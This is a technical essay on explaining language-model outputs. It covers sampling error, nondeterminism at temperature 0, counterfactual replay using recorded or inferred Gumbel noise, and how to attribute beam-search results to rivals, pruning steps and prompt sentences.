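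Sampling error puts a price on all of this. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of X with and without a sentence, and each version of the prompt gets $n$ independent runs, the standard error of the estimated difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For sentence A at temperature 1, 100 runs per version give a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.16+0.09)/100} = 0.05$. The true effect is 0.10, so a typical 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.20, which is barely enough to show that A has an effect. Using sixteen times as many runs, 1,600 per version, cuts the standard error by a factor of four to 0.0125 and narrows the interval to roughly 0.075 to 0.125.

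At that precision, leave-one-out on a prompt of twenty sentences needs 33,600 runs across 21 versions of the prompt. Shapley values for ten parts need about 1.6 million runs. Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. If none of the twenty sentences has any effect, testing each at the usual 5 percent level will still flag one on average.

In the simplest case, access to the model's probabilities makes sampling unnecessary, because two forward passes give A's exact effect on the probability of the hotel token. Estimating the chance that a long answer recommends X in any wording still requires sampling, because far too many different texts recommend X to compute the probability of each.

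### Looking at many outputs

In practice, people often judge a prompt from far fewer answers. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. The interviewees routinely sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for the model's behaviour, and found longer lists overwhelming. Before programming access was available, one had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand in ChatGPT. The interviewees did not share a definition of variation in text. One asked whether stories with different plots were similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

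Reif and colleagues then built GROVE, a tool that draws each output as a path through a graph of words. Where outputs use the same or similar words, their paths merge, so common phrases stand out and the points where answers diverge become visible. In three online studies, they compared the graph with a plain list:

| Task | Participants in the accuracy comparison | More accurate view | Average advantage |
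|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 26 | List | 6 points |
| Identify differences between two prompts, 20 outputs each | 40 | List | 10 points |

The graph made people less accurate on the last task, which is the closest to attribution. Reif and colleagues recommend combining the two views, and they caution that even hundreds of samples can miss rare outputs. With only twenty samples in the hotel example, the standard error of A's effect would be 0.11, larger than the effect itself, and about one in eight sets drawn without A would contain no X.

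*LLMbench* (2026) describes a similar tool for close reading, which repeats a prompt up to twenty times or runs it at six temperatures from 0 to 2. It treats temperature 0 as deterministic, a common assumption that often fails on real servers.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

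The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The order varies mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change a user's answer. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the main cause is not the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a graphics chip finish, as was commonly thought, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives identical results. When the company rewrote the operations to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers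 were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with the usual 26.

Long chains of thought give these small errors more chances to change the output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, over 90 percent of answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged when the computation used a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2 percent when it used 32-bit numbers. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, accuracy across the 16-bit runs had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Divergence starts where the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, and Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties are common in reasoning models.

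Deleting a sentence also changes a greedy answer most easily at near-ties. If someone deletes a sentence at temperature 0 and the answer changes, server load may therefore be the cause. Running the unedited prompt several times shows how often the answer changes without any deletion. Fixing the random seed does not prevent these changes, because a seed controls the sampler's random numbers and does not affect rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Naudot and colleagues did additional runs at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, which they call "deterministic" in quotation marks. These runs went through OpenAI's servers, and according to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" results under such settings.

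A request for temperature 0 has no effect on some recent models whose settings users cannot change. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the service ignores the request for that model. A script that asks for temperature 0 still runs, but its answers may not come from greedy decoding.

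## Replaying the same randomness with a changed input

Researchers can also take chance out of the comparison by recording the random numbers behind an answer and reusing them after changing the prompt. Unlike setting the temperature to 0, this leaves the system's settings unchanged. It also directly addresses the traveller's question of whether this run would still have recommended hotel X without the sentence about the station.

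### From averages to one run

Rerunning the edited prompt with new random numbers cannot answer that question, because even a thousand reruns would only show how often the edited prompt leads to each hotel. The same limit applies when researchers cut off a model's reasoning partway through and regenerate the rest with new random numbers.

Association is the lowest of the three levels in Pearl's hierarchy, below interventions and counterfactuals. It concerns patterns in existing records, such as that prompts mentioning the station tend to go with recommendations of X. Each level needs more information than the one below. Someone who knows every output probability before and after an edit can answer any question about the intervention, but may still be unable to answer the counterfactual.

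The missing information is how the system turns chance into an outcome. A structural causal model supplies it by writing each variable as a fixed function of its causes and a noise variable, which contains all the randomness. In a language model, the network computes the next-token probabilities $d_t$ from the text so far, and the sampler picks the token:

$$w_t = f(d_t, u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the noise at position $t$. The prompt and the noise together determine the whole text. Computing a counterfactual means finding the noise of the original run, making the change, and rerunning the same functions with that noise.

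### The Gumbel-max trick

The function $f$ can take many forms. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed one that most later work on language models has adopted. They used simulated patients with sepsis to look for cases in which a treatment policy learned by a computer would have led to a very different outcome from the recorded one.

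Their model relies on an older sampling method, the Gumbel-max trick, which picks a token as follows:

1. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and compute the noise $g_v = -\ln(-\ln r)$. Noise of this form follows the Gumbel distribution.
2. Add the noise to the token's log-probability, giving the score $\ln p(v) + g_v$.
3. Output the token with the highest score.

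To replay the choice, keep every $g_v$, compute the probabilities for the changed input, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Take the earlier example of "The dog barked at the", and suppose that starting the sentence with "At noon" makes "moon" less likely. With one particular set of noise values, the replay works out like this:

| Token | Noise | Probability | Score | Probability after the edit | Score after the edit |
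|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.31 | 0.8 | −0.02 |
| "moon" | 1.5 | 0.3 | **0.30** | 0.1 | −0.80 |
| "chair" | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.90 | 0.1 | −1.90 |

The original run chose "moon" because its noise was high. With the same noise, the edited prompt would have produced "cat".

The trick selects each token with exactly its model probability. $-\ln r$ behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1, and dividing it by $p(v)$ gives more probable tokens shorter waits on average. The token with the shortest wait always has the highest score. When independent waiting times of this kind are compared, token $v$ has the shortest wait with probability $p(v)$. Users would therefore not notice if a company switched its sampler to this method.

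### Recording the noise

Chatzi and colleagues built this sampler into two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. Their algorithm saves the state of the random number generator before each token, which in common software is a short list of integers. Saving the noise itself would take one number for every vocabulary entry at every position. To replay a run after changing one word of the output, the algorithm copies the text before that word and inserts the new word. At each later position, it restores the saved state, regenerates the noise, computes the new probabilities and picks the token with the highest score. Reusing a single seed would not be enough, because the continuation starts partway through the text and would use the random numbers at the wrong positions.

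In one example, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses everyone she loves. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and replayed the rest. The story stayed the same for the next sentence and a half and then diverged, and Maeve ended up reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words. The recorded randomness was the same in every version, so the edits caused these differences. But the differences come from a single run, so they don't show that stories about captains called Maeve end happily more often than others.

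The replay can also diverge from the original because the stored noise is tied to positions in the text. If the new version contains one extra word earlier on, the noise that helped select "island" at position 40 now applies to a different point in the sentence.

A larger test used 2,000 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers replaced one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, then regenerated everything after the change. Continuations that reused the original randomness stayed closer to the original wording than those with fresh randomness, for both models and across a range of temperatures.

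The researchers then used replay to look for bias. Each model generated census records for fictional people, with attributes such as sex, race, occupation, income and education, yielding 114 usable records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. Changing the sex in a record and replaying the rest shows what the model would have written about the same fictional person had their sex been different. When Llama's men were changed to women, most of their incomes stayed the same or fell. When its women were changed to men, most of their incomes stayed the same or rose. Comparing the original records would have missed this, since the median income was the same for both sexes. Some of the effect remained when the researchers kept every attribute between sex and income, including occupation, at its original value. Ministral gave Native American and Native Hawaiian people more education when their race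 was changed to any other, and gave Asian Americans less.

These samples are small, and the people in them are invented. A researcher could also estimate the same average effects without replay, by changing the attribute and sampling afresh, because averaging the counterfactuals over all possible runs gives the distribution for the changed input. Replay makes these estimates more precise. In the hotel example with a single draw, sentence A raises the chance of X from 0.1 to 0.2, and 100 independent runs per prompt gave a standard error of 0.05. If each run without A reuses the noise from a run with A, the answer changes in a tenth of the pairs, always in the same direction, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/100} = 0.03$. Independent sampling would need almost three times as many runs to match that.

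### Inferring the noise from a text

Usually nobody has saved the noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues infer it from the finished text and the model's probabilities. The text does not determine the noise exactly, but it rules out all values under which some other token would have won. Their algorithm draws at random from the remaining values, one position at a time:

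1. Draw the winning score. With log-probabilities as the starting point, it follows the standard Gumbel distribution whichever token won.
2. Draw a score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on that token's log-probability, cut off so that it stays below the winning score.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its score to get its noise.

Replaying this noise through the unchanged model reproduces the original text, so any difference after changing the model is due to that change. A second draw of the noise may give a different counterfactual, so the method produces a distribution of possible texts. If the noise was recorded during the original run, there is only one counterfactual text.

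Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check whether techniques for modifying models have side effects. One such technique, MEMIT, changes a single fact by editing a model's weights. They used it on two copies of GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, so that one placed the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and the other placed koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. The original model continued 500 Wikipedia sentences from their first five words, and the researchers then replayed the continuations through each modified model using the same randomness. Hardly any of the sentences concerned museums or koalas, so a precise edit should have left them unchanged, but the replayed text differed from the original by an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent.

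MEMIT was the most precise technique tested. The others, which steered a model's internal representations or trained it to follow instructions, changed unrelated text more. But even MEMIT's koala edit changed an unrelated sentence about a species of moth, placing it in Switzerland and northern Italy instead of Mexico and Central America.

The edits also did not always make the intended change. For 75 sentences that put the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 percent of the counterfactuals put it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. When the city did change, other details often changed too. One counterfactual changed the Louvre's founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding date from 1308 to 1108.

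### When different samplers disagree

A simpler sampler divides a line of length 1 into one interval per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a random point. It produces the same output probabilities as Gumbel noise, but its counterfactuals depend on the order of the intervals. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes whose probabilities change from (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2) to (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The original run produced outcome 2. With the intervals in numerical order, the counterfactual is outcome 3, although outcome 3 has become less likely and outcome 2 has not. Swapping the last two intervals changes the counterfactual to outcome 4.

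To rule out results like the switch to outcome 3, Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. Suppose the original run produced token $i$, and a change turns the probabilities $p$ into $p'$. The replay may switch to token $j$ only if $j$ has gained relative to $i$. In symbols, it must not switch to $j$ when

$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

The Gumbel-max trick always meets this condition. Token $i$ was chosen because its score was higher than $j$'s. With the noise fixed, changing the input adds $\ln(p'_i/p_i)$ to the score of $i$ and $\ln(p'_j/p_j)$ to the score of $j$. If the first amount is at least as large as the second, $i$ still scores higher than $j$.

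Truncated sampling can break this guarantee because it can exclude a token entirely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), top-k sampling keeps the two most likely, and the run produces token 2. An edit changes the probabilities to (0.4, 0.27, 0.33). The ratio of token 2's probability to token 1's has risen from 60 to 67.5 percent, but token 3 is now more likely than token 2, so truncation removes token 2 and the replay may return token 1. In tests by Chatzi and colleagues, replay under top-k and top-p still stayed closer to the original than fresh sampling did. Ravfogel and colleagues treat truncation as part of the network's computation, so they compare the probabilities after truncation.

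Stability does not single out one answer either. Take three tokens whose probabilities change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), in a run that produced token 1. The chances of each token in the counterfactual are:

| Sampler | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Intervals in the order 1, 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

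When the intervals are laid out in listed order, an original choice of token 1 means that the random number was below 0.5. After the change, token 1 covers the line from 0 to 0.3 and token 2 covers it from 0.3 to 0.6. Reusing the number therefore gives token 1 with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, token 2 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and never token 3. With Gumbel noise, stability implies that no run switches to token 1, because both other tokens have become more likely relative to it. Every run that now produces token 1 also did so before, which again gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The probabilities for tokens 2 and 3 come from averaging over the possible noise values.

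All three samplers satisfy stability for this change, and their output probabilities match one another both before and after it, so no number of reruns could distinguish them. But they differ on whether this run could have produced token 3.

One response is to report only what holds for every possible sampler. Here the chance of keeping token 1 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and the chance of switching to token 3 anywhere from 0 to 0.8. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which studies sequences of decisions with uncertain results, notes that such bounds are often too wide to be informative without added assumptions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives bounds for the harder case in which the probabilities are also uncertain.

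Another response is to justify the choice of sampler. Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, train a family of samplers to make estimates of counterfactual effects as precise as possible. Ravfogel and colleagues use a classic theory of choice, in which a person adds independent random noise to the appeal of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If a model chooses among more than two tokens this way, with its logits as the appeal, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. But this argument assumes that the theory describes the sampler.

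A doctor may be unable to solve this problem, since nobody can look up how chance entered a patient's illness, but a language model's sampler is software whose code its developers can read. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, treats ordinary token-by-token sampling, including top-k and top-p, as a fixed function of the probabilities and a recorded random number. If the system used intervals, the correct counterfactual must also use intervals, in the order the system used. Gumbel noise inferred afterwards would describe a different system with the same output probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using the same sampler for the original and the replay.

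### Tokens and meanings

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that replay preserves tokens, but users care about what the tokens mean. In their example, an agent in a text adventure sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual replaces the bear with a lion, and option 2 in the new list is to face the lion. Because the agent picked "2" in the original run, reusing that run's noise makes "2" more likely in the replay. The agent's cautious choice therefore makes it more likely to act bravely. The same effect appears in the three-token example, where token 1 has a probability of 0.3 under the changed input but 0.6 in the replay.

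Their remedy adds a variable for the meaning of an action, such as "cautious" or "courageous". The method first infers the noise behind the original action's meaning. It then uses that noise to work out how likely each meaning would be in the new situation. Finally, it samples new actions and weights them to match those meanings. The method needs only text samples from the model, but it needs many of them, and someone has to define the meanings or have another model propose them.

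In one test, the researchers steered GPT2-XL from the style of biographies about men towards the style of biographies about women, and checked whether the person kept the same profession. On 250 biographies, the most likely profession changed in 40 percent of cases with token-level replay and 4 percent with the new method. In a second test, they changed the last token of a prompt, and the emotion of the continuation changed in 32 percent of cases with token-level replay and 2 percent with the new method. The gap was smaller when a language model devised the categories itself, at 54 percent with token-level replay and 27 percent with the new method.

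Much of this advantage follows from the design, since the method steers text towards the original category and the test measures whether the category stayed the same. The category labels can also be misleading. In one example, a classifier's label for a biography changed from journalist to attorney, which counted as a failure of token-level replay, but the new text described someone with a law degree who was "currently managing editor" of a weekly column.

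The two methods also suit different purposes. Token-level replay is right for explaining what a particular run did, because if the agent's software drew noise that strongly favoured "2", the agent would have chosen to face the lion, even if that looks out of character. The abstract version is better for predicting how an agent with a cautious disposition would act, for instance in a simulation of human behaviour.

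### Replay as a writing tool

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) applies replay to human-written text. A teacher may want to show a student a better version of their essay that still resembles the original. The system computes the noise that would have made a language model write the student's text, then replays it with a prompt for a higher or lower score on one criterion, such as wording. It multiplies the noise by a factor $\beta$, and larger values keep the result closer to the original.

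The tests used summaries by school pupils and essays by university students learning English. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many characters change. Score agreement measures how well the requested score matches the one a judge model gave, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without training on scored student writing.

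| Version | Similarity, summaries | Score agreement, summaries | Similarity, essays | Score agreement, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no replay | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Untrained, replay | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| Trained, no replay | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Trained, replay | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

The training improves score agreement, and replay keeps the rewritten text similar to the student's. The added similarity barely reduces agreement for summaries but reduces it by a third for essays. Four experienced English teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries, with one version in each pair produced by replay and the other by a model told to make minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the replayed version closer to the student's text 62 percent of the time. They did not find it significantly more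 useful overall.

McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that the results are counterfactuals about a stand-in model, since students plan and revise rather than write token by token. Another reason to treat the system as a way of steering text is that the replay runs under different settings from the ones used to infer the noise. The main tests used a $\beta$ of 0.1 or 0.05, and shrinking Gumbel noise to a tenth is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.1, so even an unchanged prompt might not return the student's original words. The method also depends heavily on including the student's text in the prompt. In a test with the untrained model and $\beta$ at 1, similarity was 0.61 with the text and 0.33 without it.

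### Replaying many candidates

These studies each replay a single text. Simmons leaves out search over whole sequences, such as beam search, calling it "more involved". Replaying a system that selects one of many candidates also requires the random numbers used for the discarded candidates, with a record of the candidate and position each number belongs to. If all the candidates shared one stream of random numbers, an edit that made the first candidate longer would shift the numbers for all the others.

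The selector also has to run again on the new candidates with the edited prompt, reusing any randomness of its own, such as a judge model's sampling or random tie-breaking. Some systems stop early once enough candidates agree, so the edited version may need candidates that the original run never generated, which have no recorded noise. Inferring the noise afterwards is also harder, because the user sees only the winner, and the hidden candidates could have been any texts that would have lost to it.

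With complete records, replay can separate the effects of the two sentences in the hotel prompt. Suppose the system drew four candidates, one recommending X and three recommending Y, and the selector chose X. Deleting sentence B, which asks for brevity, leaves all four candidates unchanged, but the selector now picks Y, so the user would have received Y. Deleting sentence A, about the station, leaves the three Y candidates unchanged and halves the chance that the fourth recommends X. Whether the fourth would have switched to Y depends on its recorded noise. If it would have switched, the user received X only because both sentences were in the prompt.

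## Outputs found by beam search

Standard beam search draws no random numbers, so a researcher can find out what it would have returned for a different prompt just by running it again with that prompt. Only rounding differences on the server can make the result vary by chance. Explaining the result is harder, because it depends on partial texts that the search dropped before they were complete.

### How the search works

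The number of partial texts that beam search keeps, $k$, is the beam width. The full procedure is:

1. Start with an empty text.
2. Extend every unfinished text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, adding the token's log-probability to the text's score. Texts that already end in a stop token stay as they are.
3. Keep the $k$ texts with the highest scores and discard the rest, which researchers call pruning.
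4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the highest-scoring text in the beam is complete, then return it.

A beam width of 1 gives greedy decoding. With a width of 10 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each round compares up to 320,000 candidates and permanently discards all but 10.

Every added token lowers a text's log-probability, so these scores favour short texts. Length normalisation counteracts this by dividing the score by the number of tokens. For example, a two-token text with a log-probability of −2 beats a five-token text with −4 on the plain score. After normalisation, their scores are −1 and −0.8, so the five-token text wins.

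### A worked example

Suppose that every text has two words and that only three first words are possible:

| First word | Its probability | Probability of its best continuation | Probability of the complete text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| b | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| c | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Greedy decoding chooses *a* and returns a text with probability 0.16. A beam of width 2 keeps *a* and *b*, drops *c*, and returns *b*'s text, with probability 0.21. A beam of width 3 keeps all three and finds *c*'s text, which is the most probable.

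The width-2 search returned b because it had dropped c before computing that c's continuation was certain. Nothing in b's own probabilities shows this.

Suppose that deleting a sentence from the prompt changes the first-word probabilities to 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36 but doesn't change the probabilities of the continuations. The beam keeps b and c, and the search returns c. The probability of b's text falls only from 0.21 to 0.204, so leave-one-out gives the sentence a score of $\ln(0.21/0.204) = 0.03$. Deleting a different sentence might lower the probability of b's continuation from 0.6 to 0.5. That sentence scores 0.18, six times as much, but the search still returns b, because b's new probability of 0.175 is higher than a's 0.16.

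The output would be even more fragile if b and c had closer probabilities at the first word. If b had started at 0.301 and c at 0.299, moving 0.3 percentage points from a to c would have changed the output without changing b's probability.

### Search errors and model errors

A search error occurs when the procedure misses the most probable text, as the width-2 beam did. A model error occurs when the model gives its highest probability to a bad text. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) measured both in machine translation, where beam search was the standard procedure.

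One search algorithm is guaranteed to find the most probable translation without checking every possibility. It relies on the fact that adding a token always lowers a text's probability. The algorithm starts with the score of the beam search result as a threshold, follows one continuation at a time, and abandons any partial text whose score falls below the threshold. Whenever it finds a better complete text, it raises the threshold.

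The test set was the 2,169 sentences of WMT15 English-German, a standard translation benchmark. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable text | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and still missed the most probable text for 53.6 percent of sentences.

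For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the stop token. This can happen because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the stop token has a probability of 0.001 at the first position and each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the good translation has a probability of $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008, which is lower than that of the empty one. Beam search usually avoids this outcome because the stop token ranks too low at the first position to stay in the beam. The user gets a sensible translation because the search discarded the more probable empty one early on.

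"It was the most probable text" is therefore often a false explanation of a beam search output, and in this experiment it was false for most sentences. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that beam search found translations about as good as the most probable ones of the same length. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to texts of the same length as the beam search result, and both methods scored 37.0 BLEU.

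The exact figures are specific to the translation models of the time. A larger model in the same study gave its highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8 percent of sentences, half the rate of the smaller one. Length normalisation removed the bias towards short texts, and exact search then reached a BLEU score of 36.4. But the output with the highest normalised score is best by a measure other than probability, and an explanation has to name that measure.

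### Does the output maximise something else?

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for a quantity that beam search does maximise. They started from surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is high for improbable tokens. For greedy decoding, the quantity is

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{t} \Bigl(u_t(y_t) - \min_{v} u_t(v)\Bigr)^2$$

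where $u_t(v)$ is the surprisal of token $v$ at position $t$. The sum is a penalty, or regulariser, that grows whenever the text uses a token other than the most probable one at that point. The number $\lambda$ sets its strength. With $\lambda$ at 0, the best text is the most probable one, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the best text becomes the greedy one. In the worked example, c's text has the highest value for $\lambda$ below about 0.86, b's text from there to about 15, and a's text above that.

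For wider beams, the formula applies to sets of $k$ texts. The penalty at each step depends on how far the set's total surprisal is above the lowest total possible for any $k$ of the current candidates. When $\lambda$ is unlimited, the best set is the final beam.

Meister and colleagues connected this penalty to a hypothesis in cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. Beam search keeps only unsurprising candidates at each step, so it tends to avoid texts with spikes in surprisal. In their translation experiments, BLEU rose as surprisal became more even. On 1,000 English-French sentences, widening the beam from 5 to 500 in ordinary beam search reduced BLEU from 36.4 to 14.7, but BLEU stayed near 36 when the search also penalized uneven surprisal.

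This is good evidence about average behaviour, but it explains less about a single output. The exact version of the objective holds for every output, but with an unlimited $\lambda$ it only restates the pruning rule: c was pruned because it was not among the two least surprising first words. Saying that a text was chosen for its even surprisal would be more informative, but it can be wrong for a particular text. Suppose two first words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their most probable second words have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. Greedy decoding returns the first text, whose words have surprisals of 0.51 and 1.61. The other text is more probable, at 0.16 against 0.12, and its surprisal is even, at 0.92 for each word.

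The hypothesis is incomplete even for averages. Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023), in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, added to each partial text's score the best score it could gain over the next few tokens. One token of this lookahead would let even a width-1 search find c in the worked example. On 100 English-French sentences, looking two tokens ahead gave the best BLEU overall, although the translations had more uneven surprisal than those from ordinary beam search. Looking three tokens ahead instead of two found more probable texts but gave a lower BLEU, so probability alone does not explain quality either.

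### Rivals, steps and margins

A fuller explanation of a beam search output names its rivals, the step at which the search dropped each one, and the margin. For the width-2 search in the worked example, the record looks like this, with margins in log-probability:

| Rival | Where it lost to b | Margin | If the search had kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | After the first word | 0.34 | It would have beaten b by 0.17 |
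| a | Between the complete texts | 0.27 | It was already complete |

The last column takes extra computation, because someone has to extend c after the search has dropped it. The step at which the search dropped c matters as much as the margin, because a comparison of only the complete texts ranks c above b, which makes the output look like a mistake without showing where it happened.

Most interfaces show users only the final text, according to *generAItor* (2024), which presents a tool that displays the search as a tree users can explore and edit. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) lists similar displays going back to 2017, mostly for correcting translations. However, a plain beam search tree has only $k$ branches at each level, so with a width of 2 it would show a and b but omit c, the rival that mattered most.

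The record shows which decisions were close but not which parts of the prompt determined them. Contrastive attribution estimates how much each part contributed to the model's preference for one alternative over another. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) used the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution scores usually give the most weight to "from", the word just before the prediction. Asking why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", and asking why it didn't predict "walking" highlights "stop". Yin and Neubig also tested sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammatical form, such as "teenagers", which requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Overall, contrastive scores matched these known words better than ordinary scores did, for both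 GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo.

Yin and Neubig compared single next tokens, but the same idea applies to a pruning decision. If the search drops rival $r$ at step $t$ and keeps text $s$, the margin is

$$m(x) = \log P(s_{\le t} \mid x) - \log P(r_{\le t} \mid x)$$

where $s_{\le t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of $s$. The score of a sentence is the amount by which deleting it lowers $m$. In the worked example, deleting the sentence with the standard score of 0.03 moves the margin between b and c from 0.34 to −0.06, so its contrastive score is 0.39. The change of sign shows that the two candidates have swapped places.

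The right text to compare with the rival is the lowest-ranked one that survived the step, because the rival would have had to outrank it to stay in the beam. In a wide beam, this survivor may itself be eliminated later. A sentence can then change the output by affecting which of two texts survives the step, even though the user never sees either text.

Choosing which rival to examine takes care because each step discards thousands of candidates, most of which were never likely to be kept. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes by small models under greedy decoding. They located the first wrong token and accepted an alternative only if substituting it led the model to a correct answer. Between 17 and 41 percent of the failures on four benchmarks yielded a usable pair, and the attributions were informative for only some of these. They also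 required the wrong token to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the alternative, to guard against rounding effects. In beam search, this rule would exclude the close decisions that a small edit can most easily reverse, including the one between b and c.

Pruning also either keeps a candidate or drops it, so an edit that brings a rival close to the cut-off but not past it has no visible effect. *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search* (Meister, Amini and colleagues, 2021) replaces the cut-off with a random draw of $k$ candidates, in which the probability of drawing a set is proportional to the product of its members' weights. If the weights are the first-word probabilities, c survives the first step 57 percent of the time with the original prompt and 69 percent after the deletion. With a temperature of 0.1, which sharpens the weights, these figures become 4 and 89 percent, and as the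 temperature approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary beam search. The method was designed to estimate averages over a model's outputs, but the probability of survival could also serve as an attribution target that reflects small effects. At any temperature above 0, though, this probability describes a slightly different procedure from the one that produced the output.

### Beam search over reasoning steps

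Conversational systems have abandoned token-level beam search, but researchers use a version of it for mathematical and scientific reasoning that extends partial solutions by a whole step, often a paragraph, at a time. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) describes the usual form. The generator samples several next steps for each partial solution in the beam. A process reward model, a network trained to score the individual steps of a solution, then scores all the results, and the search keeps the highest-scoring ones.

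The candidates in this search are random samples, so a replay again requires recorded randomness. The generator's probabilities determine which steps it is likely to propose, but the reward model's scores determine which ones are kept. A record of the pruning therefore has to use those scores instead of log-probability margins.

The choice of reward model can matter a great deal. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, kept the same small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, and compared reward models in a beam of width 4 with eight continuations per partial solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems, for three reward models built on the same network:

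| What the reward model learned from | MATH500 | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for individual steps | 59.8 | 53.3 |
| Correctness of final answers | 75.2 | 64.8 |
| Both, with estimates of when a step introduces or repairs an error | 78.6 | 65.8 |

The generator and the problems were the same in all three rows, so an attribution based on the generator's probabilities cannot explain the difference of almost 19 points on MATH500.

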